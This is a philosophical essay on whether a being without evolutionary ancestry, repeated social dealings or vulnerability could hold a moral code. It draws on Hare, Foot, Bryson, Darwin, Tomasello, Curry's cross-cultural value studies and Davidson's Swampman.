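# Can a being with no evolutionary past and no repeated social life have a moral code?

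## What is being asked, and what would count as a moral code?

A moral code is a set of standards for conduct that an agent holds itself to, and that others could identify as moral and not merely as habit, taste or strategy. All human societies have moral codes. Most scientific accounts explain this by natural selection. Our ancestors were easily hurt, lived in groups and met the same companions day after day, and those who could cooperate tended to leave more descendants. Philosophers have used gods, castaways, aliens and, lately, machines to ask whether a being with a quite different history could also have a moral code. They disagree, and much of the disagreement is about what "moral code" means.

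The being in question has no evolutionary past, meaning no line of ancestors in which natural selection shaped its dispositions. It also has no repeated interaction, meaning it never deals with the same party twice, so nobody can later reward or punish it for what it did. Finally, it is invulnerable, in the sense that nothing another agent does can make it worse off.

Each of these absences can occur without the others. A woman shipwrecked alone on an island has millions of years of ancestors but nobody to deal with, and she could still be harmed if a pirate landed and robbed her. A robot switched on this morning in a crowded market has no ancestors, but the stallholders will see it again tomorrow and could smash it if it cheats them. A villager protected by a spell from every injury and loss would have both ancestors and daily dealings with neighbours, but could not be harmed. Evidence about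 castaways therefore concerns the lack of partners and has no direct bearing on the robot, which lacks ancestors.

A being without repeated interaction might meet nobody, like the castaway, or it might meet thousands of strangers once each, like a traveller who never turns back. The traveller can still treat people well or badly in these one-shot encounters (single dealings with no later meeting and no effect on reputation). Invulnerability is also different from self-sufficiency, which means having nothing to gain from another agent's help. For example, a ghost whom nobody can hurt may still want somebody to deliver a letter.

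### Four questions in one

The question "Could it have a moral code?" combines several questions, and writers often offer evidence on one as an answer to another. The origin question is how a moral code could first arise in such a being. The possession question is whether the being could have one, however it got it. An evolutionary account of human morality could be right in every detail and still leave the possession question open, just as a history of how people took up chess does not settle whether something without that history can play.

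Another question is whether having a moral code requires being motivated to follow it. A being might understand a code perfectly and apply it correctly to every case, yet not care about following it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, very few moral realists (who think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants) believe their arguments leave a rational person free to ask "So what? What is that to me?" Some philosophers do leave that open. The remaining question is whether we could recognize such a being's moral code if it had one. We might mistake its rules for tics, or the reverse.

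A norm is a standard of what agents must, may or must not do, and breaching it gives grounds for criticism. A moral norm is one that belongs to a moral code. A moral agent is a being that can understand moral norms and govern its behaviour by them, which is why others can hold it to account. Reciprocity means returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm. A moral code may demand reciprocity but need not consist of it. For example, a rule against torturing captives holds whether or not the captives could ever reciprocate.

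Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must have human features beyond rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories apply morality only to rational beings with certain human features, such as fallibility and vulnerability, because those features make it rational for them to endorse it. Others apply it to every rational being, including God. Theories of the first kind exclude an invulnerable being by definition.

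### Hare and the form of a code

The same entry separates two senses of "morality". In the normative sense, the word refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under certain conditions. In the descriptive sense, it refers to a code that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. The question of whether a being could *have* a moral code uses the descriptive sense, which allows for a morality held by a single individual. For her code to count as a morality, she must be willing for others to follow it successfully, but she need not demand that they do.

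A definition must still distinguish a moral code from a diet or a set of chess openings. David Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, sorts the features that philosophers have proposed into formal ones, such as universalisability and overridingness, and material ones, which concern benefit and harm. Other definitions identify a moral code by what it does for a group.

The best-known formal test comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that a moral judgement is a prescription with two properties. First, it is universalisable, which means that whoever makes it about one situation must be prepared to make it about every precisely similar situation, real or hypothetical, regardless of who occupies which position. Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) distinguishes this from generality, since a universal principle can be as detailed as you like, provided it names no individuals. Second, it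 is overriding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his account, to assent sincerely to "A ought to do this" is to have an overriding desire that A do it. If A is oneself and the act seems practicable, that desire amounts to an intention. Hare thereby merges two of the four questions, because on his account a being that understands a moral code but isn't moved by it doesn't sincerely hold it.

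Neither property involves ancestors, partners or injury, so our being seems likely to pass the test, but a difficulty arises when Hare applies it. In his standard example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B would like to jail A. But if B judges that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should jail him, and he is unlikely to accept that. The argument works only because B doesn't want to be jailed, and an invulnerable being would have no similar punishment to avoid.

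But Hare held that the argument works even if B owes nothing to anybody, because the principle still implies "let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation". In his later work, "I" implies no particular nature, so each of us, when prescribing universally, must prescribe for the case of being anyone at all. He was even prepared to consider being a stove or a mountain, though idly, since nothing that happened to him then would matter to him. By that reasoning, the invulnerable being must prescribe for the case in which it is fragile. It is less clear whether it could do so seriously, since it knows the case will never arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, it is also doubtful whether "my being Napoleon" describes a possible situation. Hare also accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements.

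Hare's theory suggests which parts of a human code such a being might do without. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on fairly simple principles they absorbed in childhood, and they feel compunction when they break them. They need these principles because they are often short of time, because new situations resemble old ones, and because they are apt to "cook" their reasoning in their own favour. At the critical level, they work out a principle, as specific as necessary, for the case in hand. A being that reasoned fast and without bias could manage with critical thinking alone, but it would then lack the guilt that Hare valued. He imagined smuggling a fugitive out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about it. He was sure the lie would be right, yet he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. But his case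 for building such feelings into our characters rests largely on human limits, and it is not obvious that it applies to a being without them.

### Foot and the content of a code

In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) argued that Hare's kind of test counts far too many principles as moral. If only form matters, then a ban on circling trees left-handed, or on watching hedgehogs by moonlight, could be somebody's basic moral principle without further explanation. She drew an analogy with rudeness. To call behaviour rude is to condemn it, but the word applies only where the behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect. A man who calls it "rude" to walk slowly up to a front door, and who does not think that this offends anyone, has abandoned the concept of rudeness rather than formed an eccentric opinion about it. Foot held that "duty" and "virtue" have similar conditions of use,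 concerning harm, advantage and importance.

Her most quoted example comes from a paper of the following year, "Moral Beliefs". Someone claims that it is a duty to clasp one's hands three times in an hour, and praises others for doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), her argument is that we could not take this for a moral judgement without some special background connecting the clasping to human good or harm. Sincerity and consistency would not make it one. Mary Midgley, in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, recalls a similar case of Foot's, a man who never treads on the lines between paving stones and expects the same of everybody else. Midgley reports that Foot proposed seriousness as a second mark of the moral, alongside content.

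The obvious objection is that this test rules out alien moral codes, which is a problem when the being in question is so alien. Foot answered that if people defend a rule in an entirely different way from how we defend moral rules, then their point of view is non-moral, and it is not unfair to them to say so. She conceded that we could draw the line in the wrong place. Nietzsche wanted more suffering in the world, for example, but she thought any criterion that did not count him as a moralist would be mistaken. He counts as one because he connected suffering with strength and individuality, and a reader can recognize these as reasons. But she held that a person who counts only harm to himself as harm has put himself outside moral discussion.

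Some evidence goes against Foot. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that many people morally condemn acts that they do not think harm anyone, such as flag-burning. It also seems possible to raise a child to believe that it is morally wrong for grown men to wear shorts. But according to the encyclopedia entry, everything that any society regards as a morality includes some concern with harm. Perhaps a moral code needs that concern somewhere, but not in every rule. This thesis would be weaker than Foot's and easier to defend.

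Whether the being meets Foot's condition depends largely on the word "human". Read strictly, the condition would exclude a creature devoted to the welfare of another species, which seems wrong. If a code must bear on good or harm to *somebody*, the being's own invulnerability is no obstacle, because its code can concern harm to others. A being alone in an empty universe would have more difficulty meeting the condition, because there would be nobody else its code could concern.

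### Bryson and the work a code does

Functional tests identify a moral code by what it does, regardless of how an agent holds it or what reasons the agent gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several. Joshua Greene takes morality to be a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish people gain from cooperating. Jonathan Haidt's definition also includes institutions and practices, with the same function of restraining self-interest and making cooperative societies possible. The entry raises two problems with such definitions. Many judgements that nobody would call moral also help societies to run, and some moralities are dysfunctional. A defender can reply to the second problem that a morality can fail at its function and still be a morality, just as a failing heart is still a heart.

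In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) develops a version of this view meant to apply beyond human beings. She assumes that ethics has coevolved with our species and our societies. She has since defined ethics more bluntly as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society, an equilibrium that its members negotiate or arrive at by accident. She uses yeast as a model. One strain makes more digestive enzyme than it needs and so feeds its neighbours, while another makes too little and lives off the first. Together they use the available food better than either strain does alone.

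Yeast cells have no choice, so Bryson adds conditions for a moral action. The agent must have more than one option, a society must consider at least one option more socially beneficial than the rest, and the agent must be able to recognise which option the society approves and act on that. Monkeys meet these conditions, and so do well-trained pets, which people judge by human norms. Monkeys can also judge people by monkey norms. When Bryson once broke a capuchin rule that whoever holds a thing owns it, the entire colony barked.

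Bryson's conditions require a society, but the agent need not come from it or stay in it. A visitor who passes through once could act morally or immorally by the locals' standards, provided the visitor can tell what they approve of. The agent doesn't need an evolutionary past either, since Bryson has no doubt that people can program a machine to recognise acceptable conduct. (Bryson opposes treating machines as responsible agents for a separate reason, which is that the makers control what the machines are and should answer for it.) The account does not allow for moral action where there is no society. David Wong's functional view leaves a little more room for this, because he includes helping individuals to rank their own motivations among the functions of a morality, and a hermit might need that as much as anyone.

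### One strange rule, three tests

Suppose the being never moves a stone from where it has come to rest. It would abandon any project rather than move one, and it wants everyone to keep the same rule, whatever their position. When asked why, it says only that stones must lie where they lie. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's fable about creatures who care only about correctly sized heaps of pebbles raises a similar puzzle.) In a second version, the being is alone but keeps the rule for the sake of small animals that live under the stones. In a third, it has come to a valley where farmers mark the edges of their fields with stones, so the rule keeps the peace. In a fourth, an ordinary farmer in the valley leaves the stones alone because his neighbours would beat him if he didn't.

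| Who keeps the rule, and why | Formal test | Content test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The being, alone: "stones must lie where they lie" | moral | not moral | not moral |
| The being, alone: to spare the animals underneath | moral | moral | not moral |
| The being, in the valley: "stones must lie where they lie" | moral | not moral | moral |
| A farmer, in the valley: for fear of the neighbours | not moral | not moral | moral |

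Nobody moves a stone in any of these cases, so we could not tell them apart by behaviour alone. The content verdict changes with the reason the agent would give, and the functional verdict changes with the surroundings. The formal verdict changes only in the last row, where the farmer would move a stone at the first chance to do so unseen.

Unlike the farmer, our being could never benefit from a good reputation among the neighbours, because it has nothing to fear from them and will not meet them again. This removes one of the most common reasons for suspecting that someone's morality is only strategy. The rule might still be a habit or a taste, which is Foot's worry.

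The functional column also shows how a definition can settle the title question without inquiry. If morality is by definition a set of adaptations, in the biologist's sense, a being with no evolutionary past has no morality. If it is by definition whatever regulates a continuing shared life, a being that never shares one has no morality either, however much it gives up for strangers. Each "no" follows from a decision about how to use a word, and someone who decided differently could answer "yes" on the same facts. Hare's test has the opposite risk, that anything with a rigid enough rule would count as having a moral code. Wong complains more generally that arguments about the content and authority of morality take one definition or another for granted, and that the variation among definitions undermines those arguments. Functional claims are more useful as hypotheses about why human beings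 came to have moral codes. Evidence can then count for or against them, and we can still ask whether something else could also produce a code.

### Would its moral words mean what ours mean?

Suppose the being uses a word that we are inclined to translate as "wrong". Our word has a long history of quarrels, childhoods and punishments that the being's word lacks. One theory of meaning implies that the translation would be a mistake. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that "water" there refers to that other stuff, because that is what speakers there have been in causal contact with. Richard Boyd and other naturalistic moral realists gave a similar account of "good" and "right", on which such words refer to whatever properties causally regulate our use of them.

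Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment in a series of papers from the early 1990s. On Earth, they supposed, the property that regulates our moral words is one that a consequentialist theory would describe, so the words track good outcomes. On Moral Twin Earth, people are slightly quicker to feel guilt and slower to feel sympathy, and the property that regulates their moral words is one that a theory of duties would describe. Both populations use these words to evaluate people and actions and to decide what to do. If a traveller from Earth calls an act right and a Twin Earther calls it wrong, the causal theory implies that they mean different things and so don't really disagree, like two people who use "water" for different liquids. Horgan and Timmons thought that almost everyone would see a real disagreement. If so, the moral words share a meaning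 despite their different causes.

This helps the being somewhat, because it suggests that an odd causal history does not by itself disqualify a moral vocabulary. But the Twin Earthers have ancestors, neighbours and vulnerable bodies, and Horgan and Timmons stipulated that their words play the same practical role as ours. It is less clear that the words would keep that role without a shared life in which people blame, excuse and apologise. Janice Dowell has also questioned whether anyone's intuitions about an imaginary language are evidence of what its words mean.

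Sharon Street criticises realists like Boyd with a scenario in which communities use different evaluative terms. Timothy Williamson replies that the scenario does not show that both communities fail to express mind-independent truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts much of his reply but suggests that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling what to do. In that case, even if our being's word picked out exactly the property ours does, the being could know which acts had that property and still have to decide what to do. Shared meaning would explain how it could recognise those acts, but not what would motivate it to do them.

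Donald Davidson approached recognition by asking what it takes to interpret any mind. We cannot directly observe what another creature thinks, wants or means, so we have to work out all three together from what it does and utters. But the same behaviour fits endless combinations of them. A man who drinks from a glass may be thirsty and think it holds water, or he may want to die and think it holds poison. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. An interpreter has to assume that the creature mostly believes what the interpreter takes to be true and, as Davidson argued in later work on evaluation, that it mostly wants things the interpreter can see some point in wanting. Disagreement makes sense only against that background. If we could find no values in common with the creature, we would have no grounds for concluding that it had strange values, because we could no longer justify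 treating its movements as actions and its noises as speech.

If Davidson is right, anything we can recognise as having a moral code already shares some values with us. These need not be moral values. An interest in finding things out, or a preference for finishing what one begins, might be enough to start a translation. But many of the wants we use to make sense of strangers are for food, safety and company. An invulnerable being with no lasting acquaintances may have few of these, so interpreting it could be slow and uncertain. Thomas Nagel objected that arguments like Davidson's treat the limits of what we can understand as limits on what there can be. The objection seems fair, in that the being might have a moral code that no human could ever decipher. But it does not help anyone who claims that a particular being has a moral code, because anyone with grounds for that claim must already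 have interpreted the being.

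## How did evolution help to produce human morality?

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. These instincts included affection for one's young, pleasure in company, sympathy and a readiness to help companions. He thought natural selection had strengthened them, because communities with many sympathetic members would flourish and raise the most offspring.

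Darwin explains the next step through memory. Hunger, fear and anger can be overpowering, but they pass and are hard to recall vividly. The social instincts are milder and nearly always present. An animal that lives in the moment follows whichever impulse is stronger and thinks no more about it, but one that cannot help remembering will later compare the two and be miserable if it sacrificed a lasting concern to a passing one. For example, a swallow sometimes deserts a late brood when she feels the urge to migrate. Darwin wrote that if she had a human mind, she would arrive in the south and suffer agonies of remorse as she pictured her chicks dying of cold and hunger. Once such animals can talk, they can also tell one another how they expect everyone to act, and sympathy makes each of them care about that opinion.

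Darwin thought that intelligent social animals would generally have a conscience, but that what it told them would depend on how they lived. If people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he suggested, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining the foundations of social order, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him over the bees. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution. Darwin answered that many human societies had themselves resorted to killing infant girls. This is a fair reply about human history, but it doesn't fully answer Sidgwick, because a bee intelligent enough to have a conscience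 might also be able to question what it told her.

Darwin defined a moral being, without mentioning ancestry, as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He thought that "ought" expressed only the awareness of a rule of conduct, whatever the rule's origin. He attributed the social instincts to natural selection, though he admitted that we can't tell by introspection whether we inherited our sympathy or picked it up in early childhood. But he thought intellect without any social instincts would produce "an unnatural monster", so a being that had not evolved would need to get something like them another way.

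The theory explains regret better than it explains obligation. A pianist who watches television all evening instead of practising has also acted on a passing desire instead of a lasting one. She may be annoyed with herself, but she needn't think she has wronged anybody, or that anybody would be entitled to punish her. Modern accounts try to explain obligation by looking at what our ancestors needed from one another, and what happened to those who failed to provide it.

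### Partners, reputations and punishment

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello divides the evolution of morality into two stages. He places the first around 400,000 years ago, when early humans came to depend on foraging together. A hunter who cannot eat without a partner has a reason to care whether the partner will be fit to hunt tomorrow. Hunting together also involves roles, such as driving the animal and spearing it, with standards that apply to whoever fills them. Tomasello thinks that partners therefore came to regard each other as equally deserving of the spoils and entitled to complain about slacking. In the second stage, from about 150,000 years ago, groups grew, split into bands and competed with other groups. People now depended on companions they barely knew, so they relied on shared customs and enforced them even when a breach did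 not affect them.

Much of Tomasello's evidence comes from experiments with children. In one, by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and others, two three-year-olds pulled ropes together to bring marbles within reach, but one child got three marbles and the other got one. The lucky child usually gave one up to make the shares equal. Children did this much less often when they simply found the marbles. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment with food shared no more after working together than they did otherwise. In another experiment, three-year-olds protested when a puppet joined a game and broke its rules, even though they lost nothing by it. These results fit Tomasello's stages, but adults had been telling these children to share and to play properly for three years, so the experiments cannot show how much of the behaviour children inherit. Fossils cannot show when people first felt entitled to an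 equal share.

In "A Mutualistic Approach to Morality" (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that fairness evolved because people competed to be chosen as partners. They assume that early humans could choose whom to work with and could leave a bad partner for a better one. Suppose that two people catch twelve fish together, and that either could easily find an equally good partner. If one offers the other only four fish, the other leaves for somebody who will give six. If she offers eight, she keeps her partner but eats less than her competitors do. Selection therefore favours people who divide the catch evenly, or in proportion to what each contributed. Baumard and his colleagues think that being fair only when somebody is watching is risky, because opportunists misjudge who is watching and neighbours gossip about small signs of insincerity. The safest way to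 get a reputation for fairness may therefore be to care about fairness.

On this account, fairness could evolve among people who rarely worked with the same partner twice, as long as word of their reputations spread. The being in our question has no reputation to gain or lose, so competition for partners would never have shaped its behaviour.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that morality evolved mainly through punishment. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and *Moral Origins* (2012), he drew on ethnographies of mobile foragers, who typically mock, shun, expel or occasionally kill men who bully others or take too much meat. He argued that our ancestors had done the same for thousands of generations. In his account, those who couldn't control themselves left fewer descendants, and selection favoured people who absorbed the group's rules and felt shame at the thought of breaking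 them. In a comment on *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), the economist Herbert Gintis emphasises weapons. Once people had them, anybody could kill the strongest man in the group while he slept, so leaders had to persuade people rather than intimidate them.

DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, take the related view that conscience works at least partly as a defence against condemnation by third parties. People who can foresee what others will condemn can avoid doing it. An invulnerable being doesn't need this defence, and if Boehm is right about the origin of conscience, it also lacks the vulnerability that made a conscience useful.

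### Why a sense of duty?

All this might have made our ancestors helpful without making them moral. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce stresses this difference by imagining creatures that dislike killing and enjoy helping one another, and so live in peace. None of them thinks that killing is forbidden. If one of them did kill, the rest might be frightened or upset, but they would not think that the killer deserved to suffer for it. They lack our capacity to be motivated by judgements about how people ought to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the most basic evolutionary question about morality concerns this capacity.

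Joyce's explanation of that capacity begins with weakness of will. Helping a neighbour today may benefit the helper in several months, but it takes effort now, and people are bad at acting for distant benefits. Sympathy helps, but it varies with mood and is hard to feel for a neighbour who has just been rude. Someone who thinks she *must* help stops deliberating and expects to feel guilty if she fails. Moral judgment also makes people safer partners, because anyone who calls promise-breaking wrong, rather than merely expressing dislike of it, accepts that others may hold him to the rule.

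The argument is plausible, but it shows only that a sense of duty would have been useful, not that selection produced it for that use. It also suggests that moral thinking could benefit an agent even without other people, because any agent whose resolve wavers could gain from ruling out some options. A being with perfect self-control would not need this help.

### Testing the theory in 60 societies, then 256

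Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues have tried to test the idea that morality exists for the sake of cooperation. They use game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do, to identify seven kinds of problem that people can solve to their mutual benefit. They predict that every society will regard the seven corresponding behaviours as morally good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Bravery and deference are on the list because rivals can settle a dispute without a damaging fight by displaying strength or giving way to it.

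For the first test, Curry and colleagues sampled 60 societies from every major region of the world, using a large archive of ethnographies called the Human Relations Area Files. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers agreed moderately well overall but poorly about fairness, because the third reader had counted ordinary sharing as fairness. They discussed their differences until they agreed. This left 962 observations of a moral attitude to one of the behaviours, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief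 was not intimidated by others.

The figure of 961 is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions allowed the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" to count as approval. The researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and they found fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. Some of the gaps probably reflect limited ethnographies, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values.

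In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer program to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words for each of the seven values and the corresponding vices, such as "gallant" and "cowardly" for heroism, partly by brainstorming and partly with a database of related words. The program then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics. It agreed with the earlier human readings about 80 per cent of the time. But any one value is absent from most paragraphs, so the program still produced more false alarms than correct finds. For family values, it found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the human readers had identified, along with 469 that they had not.

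| Value | Found by readers in 60 societies | Estimated by program in the same 60 | Estimated by program in 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

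Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the program overestimates most of the values. They infer that it does so to much the same degree in the other 196 societies, so that the true figures there are probably close to those from the first study. More seriously, the program cannot distinguish praise from blame. It would give a paragraph that called helping one's family wicked the same score as one that called it good. The second study is therefore better evidence of which topics ethnographers raise when they write about ethics than of what people approve of. When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counter-examples. The !Kung San of southern Africa, for instance, attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead, and several peoples admire daring thefts. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between the seven values.

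Both studies looked only for values that the theory had listed in advance. They could have found a society that condemned one of the seven, which would have counted against the theory, but they could not have discovered an eighth. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the first study, pointed out that showing that morality is about cooperation also requires showing that people don't moralise anything else. They seem to moralise many other things, including sex and the treatment of corpses. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the examples of the taboo on killing cows in India and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues replied that sexual rules may solve problems of cooperation about sex, and that people may protect cows as honorary family or as symbols of the group.

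Each reply might be right, but a theory with seven categories and this much freedom of interpretation can accommodate almost any rule. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes an attempt to derive the categories instead from traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

If Curry's theory is true, our being has little use for morality, because it has no relatives, no lasting group, nobody to repay and no danger to face bravely. Curry and colleagues accept a similar consequence for individuals acting alone, who in their view need only their own preferences. Yet the theory does not require an evolved moral faculty. According to Alfano and colleagues, it concerns what morality does, and innate feelings, inherited customs, institutions or technologies could serve that function, much as people use different utensils to eat. Finding the same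 seven values everywhere would therefore leave open whether natural selection had designed anything specifically for morality.

### Morality as a by-product

Daniel Dennett remarked that people in every known culture throw spears pointed end first, and that nobody infers from this that there is a gene for doing so. Clever people with similar problems find similar solutions, and rules against killing one's neighbours might be universal for the same reason.

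In *The Difference of Being Human*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) separates the capacity to judge actions right or wrong from the codes by which people judge them, much as the capacity for language is separate from Spanish or Chinese. He thinks the codes are products of culture. The capacity requires the ability to foresee the consequences of one's actions, to value some outcomes above others, and to choose between courses of action. For example, pulling a trigger is a moral matter only for someone who knows what the bullet will do, cares about the outcome, and could have chosen not to fire. Ayala thinks natural selection favoured these abilities because they helped our ancestors to make and use tools, and that moral judgement arose as a by-product. He calls it an exaptation, meaning a feature that evolved for one function and later took on another. Feathers, for example, seem to have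 kept animals warm before they helped birds to fly.

Ayala argues that how people act can affect their survival, but that merely passing judgement is unlikely to. This argument seems weak, because Baumard holds that people choose partners by judging them, and Joyce holds that people keep to their plans by judging themselves. Ayala's three abilities are also probably not enough for morality, because a creature interested only in its own gain could have all of them. His definition of moral behaviour adds that the agent considers others "in a sympathetic way", and he attributes human empathy to intelligence as well. But Darwin, whom he cites in support, listed social instincts as a separate requirement.

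In *Evolution of Morality*, Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon (2010) distinguish three claims people might be making when they say that morality evolved. The first is that some ingredients of moral psychology evolved, such as certain emotions. The second is that a general capacity for norms evolved, which would cover etiquette and dress as well as murder. The third is that moral judgement evolved as a distinct kind of normative judgement. Machery and Mallon find reasonable support for the first two claims, but no good evidence that selection produced distinctively moral judgement.

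In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby defend the opposing view that a general-purpose mind could not produce human morality. In Cosmides's best-known experiments, people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers. They do far better when it says that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return, and Cosmides concludes that the mind has a special mechanism for catching cheats. Critics, including Sperber, argue that people do better because the wording draws their attention to the relevant cards. Even if Cosmides is right, the ability to catch cheats is only one ingredient of moral psychology, and Machery and Mallon already accept that some ingredients evolved.

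Jesse Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, describes morality as an accidental or invented by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. Unlike Ayala, he grounds moral norms in emotions. He accepts that people have some innate concern for others but, as Rosas (2012) explains, considers it too vague to guide action until a culture gives it specific content. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, emphasises how much of this content children can learn from adults who are not trying to teach, because adults "leak" their morality through emotional reactions and choice of words. In later work, Heyes thinks that children also build much of their ability to deal with norms out of general reasoning, by interacting with people who already have it. She rejects the common belief that genetic evolution specialised the human mind for this task.

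If morality is a by-product, it did not need to be selected for, so the lack of such selection does not by itself prevent a being with no evolutionary past from having a moral code. But in humans, selection was still needed to produce whatever morality is a by-product of. On Ayala's account, the being would need another source of foresight and judgement; on Prinz's, another source of emotions. On Heyes's account, it would need something like a childhood among people who already have norms, which is a problem for a being that never meets anyone twice. If Joyce is right that morality is an adaptation, the being would need another source of the sense of obligation that selection gave us.

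### Could there be another route?

Even if the adaptationists are right about human prehistory, a moral code might also arise in some other way. Natural diamonds formed under great heat and pressure deep in the Earth, but factories can grow them from gas at low pressure. To rule out other routes to morality, one would have to identify something essential to it that only our kind of history can produce. Guilt might be one candidate, since it is hard to imagine in a creature that never had anything to fear. But if Boehm is right, punishment made guilt useful to our ancestors, which leaves open whether something else could make a creature feel guilty.

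A critic might reply that a moral code must have the right history, as a banknote must. Even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from. The reply is coherent, but it is a claim about what a moral code is, and evolutionary biology provides no evidence for it. Sharon Street argues that evolution casts doubt on moral realism, but her argument concerns whether our moral beliefs are true, and a being can have a moral code even if its moral beliefs are false.

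Evolutionary history matters to the question of morality's origin because selection explains how a sense of obligation could develop, without anybody intending it, in animals whose ancestors had none. Anyone who thinks that an unevolved being has a moral code therefore has to explain where the code came from, whether from a maker, from teachers or from the being's own reasoning. We already know that particular rules can arise without selection. Ayala points out that moral norms can change greatly over short periods, and that some of them conflict with reproductive interests. A person can be persuaded by a book to stop eating meat, and pass the rule on to strangers, without any change in anyone's genes. But such people already have evolved minds, so their example does not show that a being could acquire the capacity for moral rules in the same way.

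## Could a being have a moral mind without having evolved?

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a perfect physical replica of him. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. He walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

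Swampman lets us examine the possession question by itself, because he has a man's brain and body but no evolutionary past. Suppose the original man thought it wrong for anyone to lie to get out of trouble, and had promised to lend a friend his car on Friday. Swampman would defend the rule against lying in the same words, and would lend the friend the car on Friday. But nobody can hold himself to a standard without having thoughts about it, and philosophers disagree about whether Swampman has any thoughts.

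### Is the right kind of brain enough?

If a creature's thoughts depend only on its present structure, Swampman has the man's moral code because he has the man's brain. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, sets out the case for this view before rejecting it. We can explain why a creature standing in a swamp heads for the bank, and when it will succeed, by describing what its inner states do now, without asking where they came from. Papineau grants that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water around him. Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, reaches a similar conclusion about machines. He argues that if thinking is a kind of computation, a system made of any suitable material could think, and morality isn't limited to human beings.

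This view has the most difficulty with thoughts about particular people. Papineau mentions doubts about whether his own swamp replica could think about his wife Rose, since it has never had any contact with her. Swampman has had no contact with the friend who wants the car, either. Even if he can think about this friend, he never promised her anything and only seems to remember doing so. But the rule against lying doesn't refer to particular people, and Hare held that moral principles never do. Swampman might therefore begin life with all of the man's principles but without the obligations the man had incurred.

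That would show that the being has a moral code but leave open where the code came from. Swampman has the same principles as a man with an evolutionary past, but only through an absurd coincidence.

### Do thoughts need a past?

Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts. Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them. When he utters the sound "house", he doesn't mean what Davidson meant by it, because he didn't learn it in the presence of houses. On this view, his speech against lying is no more a moral judgement than a parrot's would be. But Davidson didn't deny that an accidental or artificial creature could think. He said Swampman needed time to acquire a history of dealing with things in the world. So Swampman lacks a personal past, which he can acquire without ancestors.

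Davidson's claim that Swampman has no thoughts is hard to reconcile with his account of interpretation, which says we work out what creatures think from what they do and say. A neighbour who had not heard about the lightning would interpret Swampman successfully from the first day. Davidson could reply that the neighbour is assuming a history that never happened. But the neighbour's predictions would still come true, so it is unclear what difference having thoughts would make.

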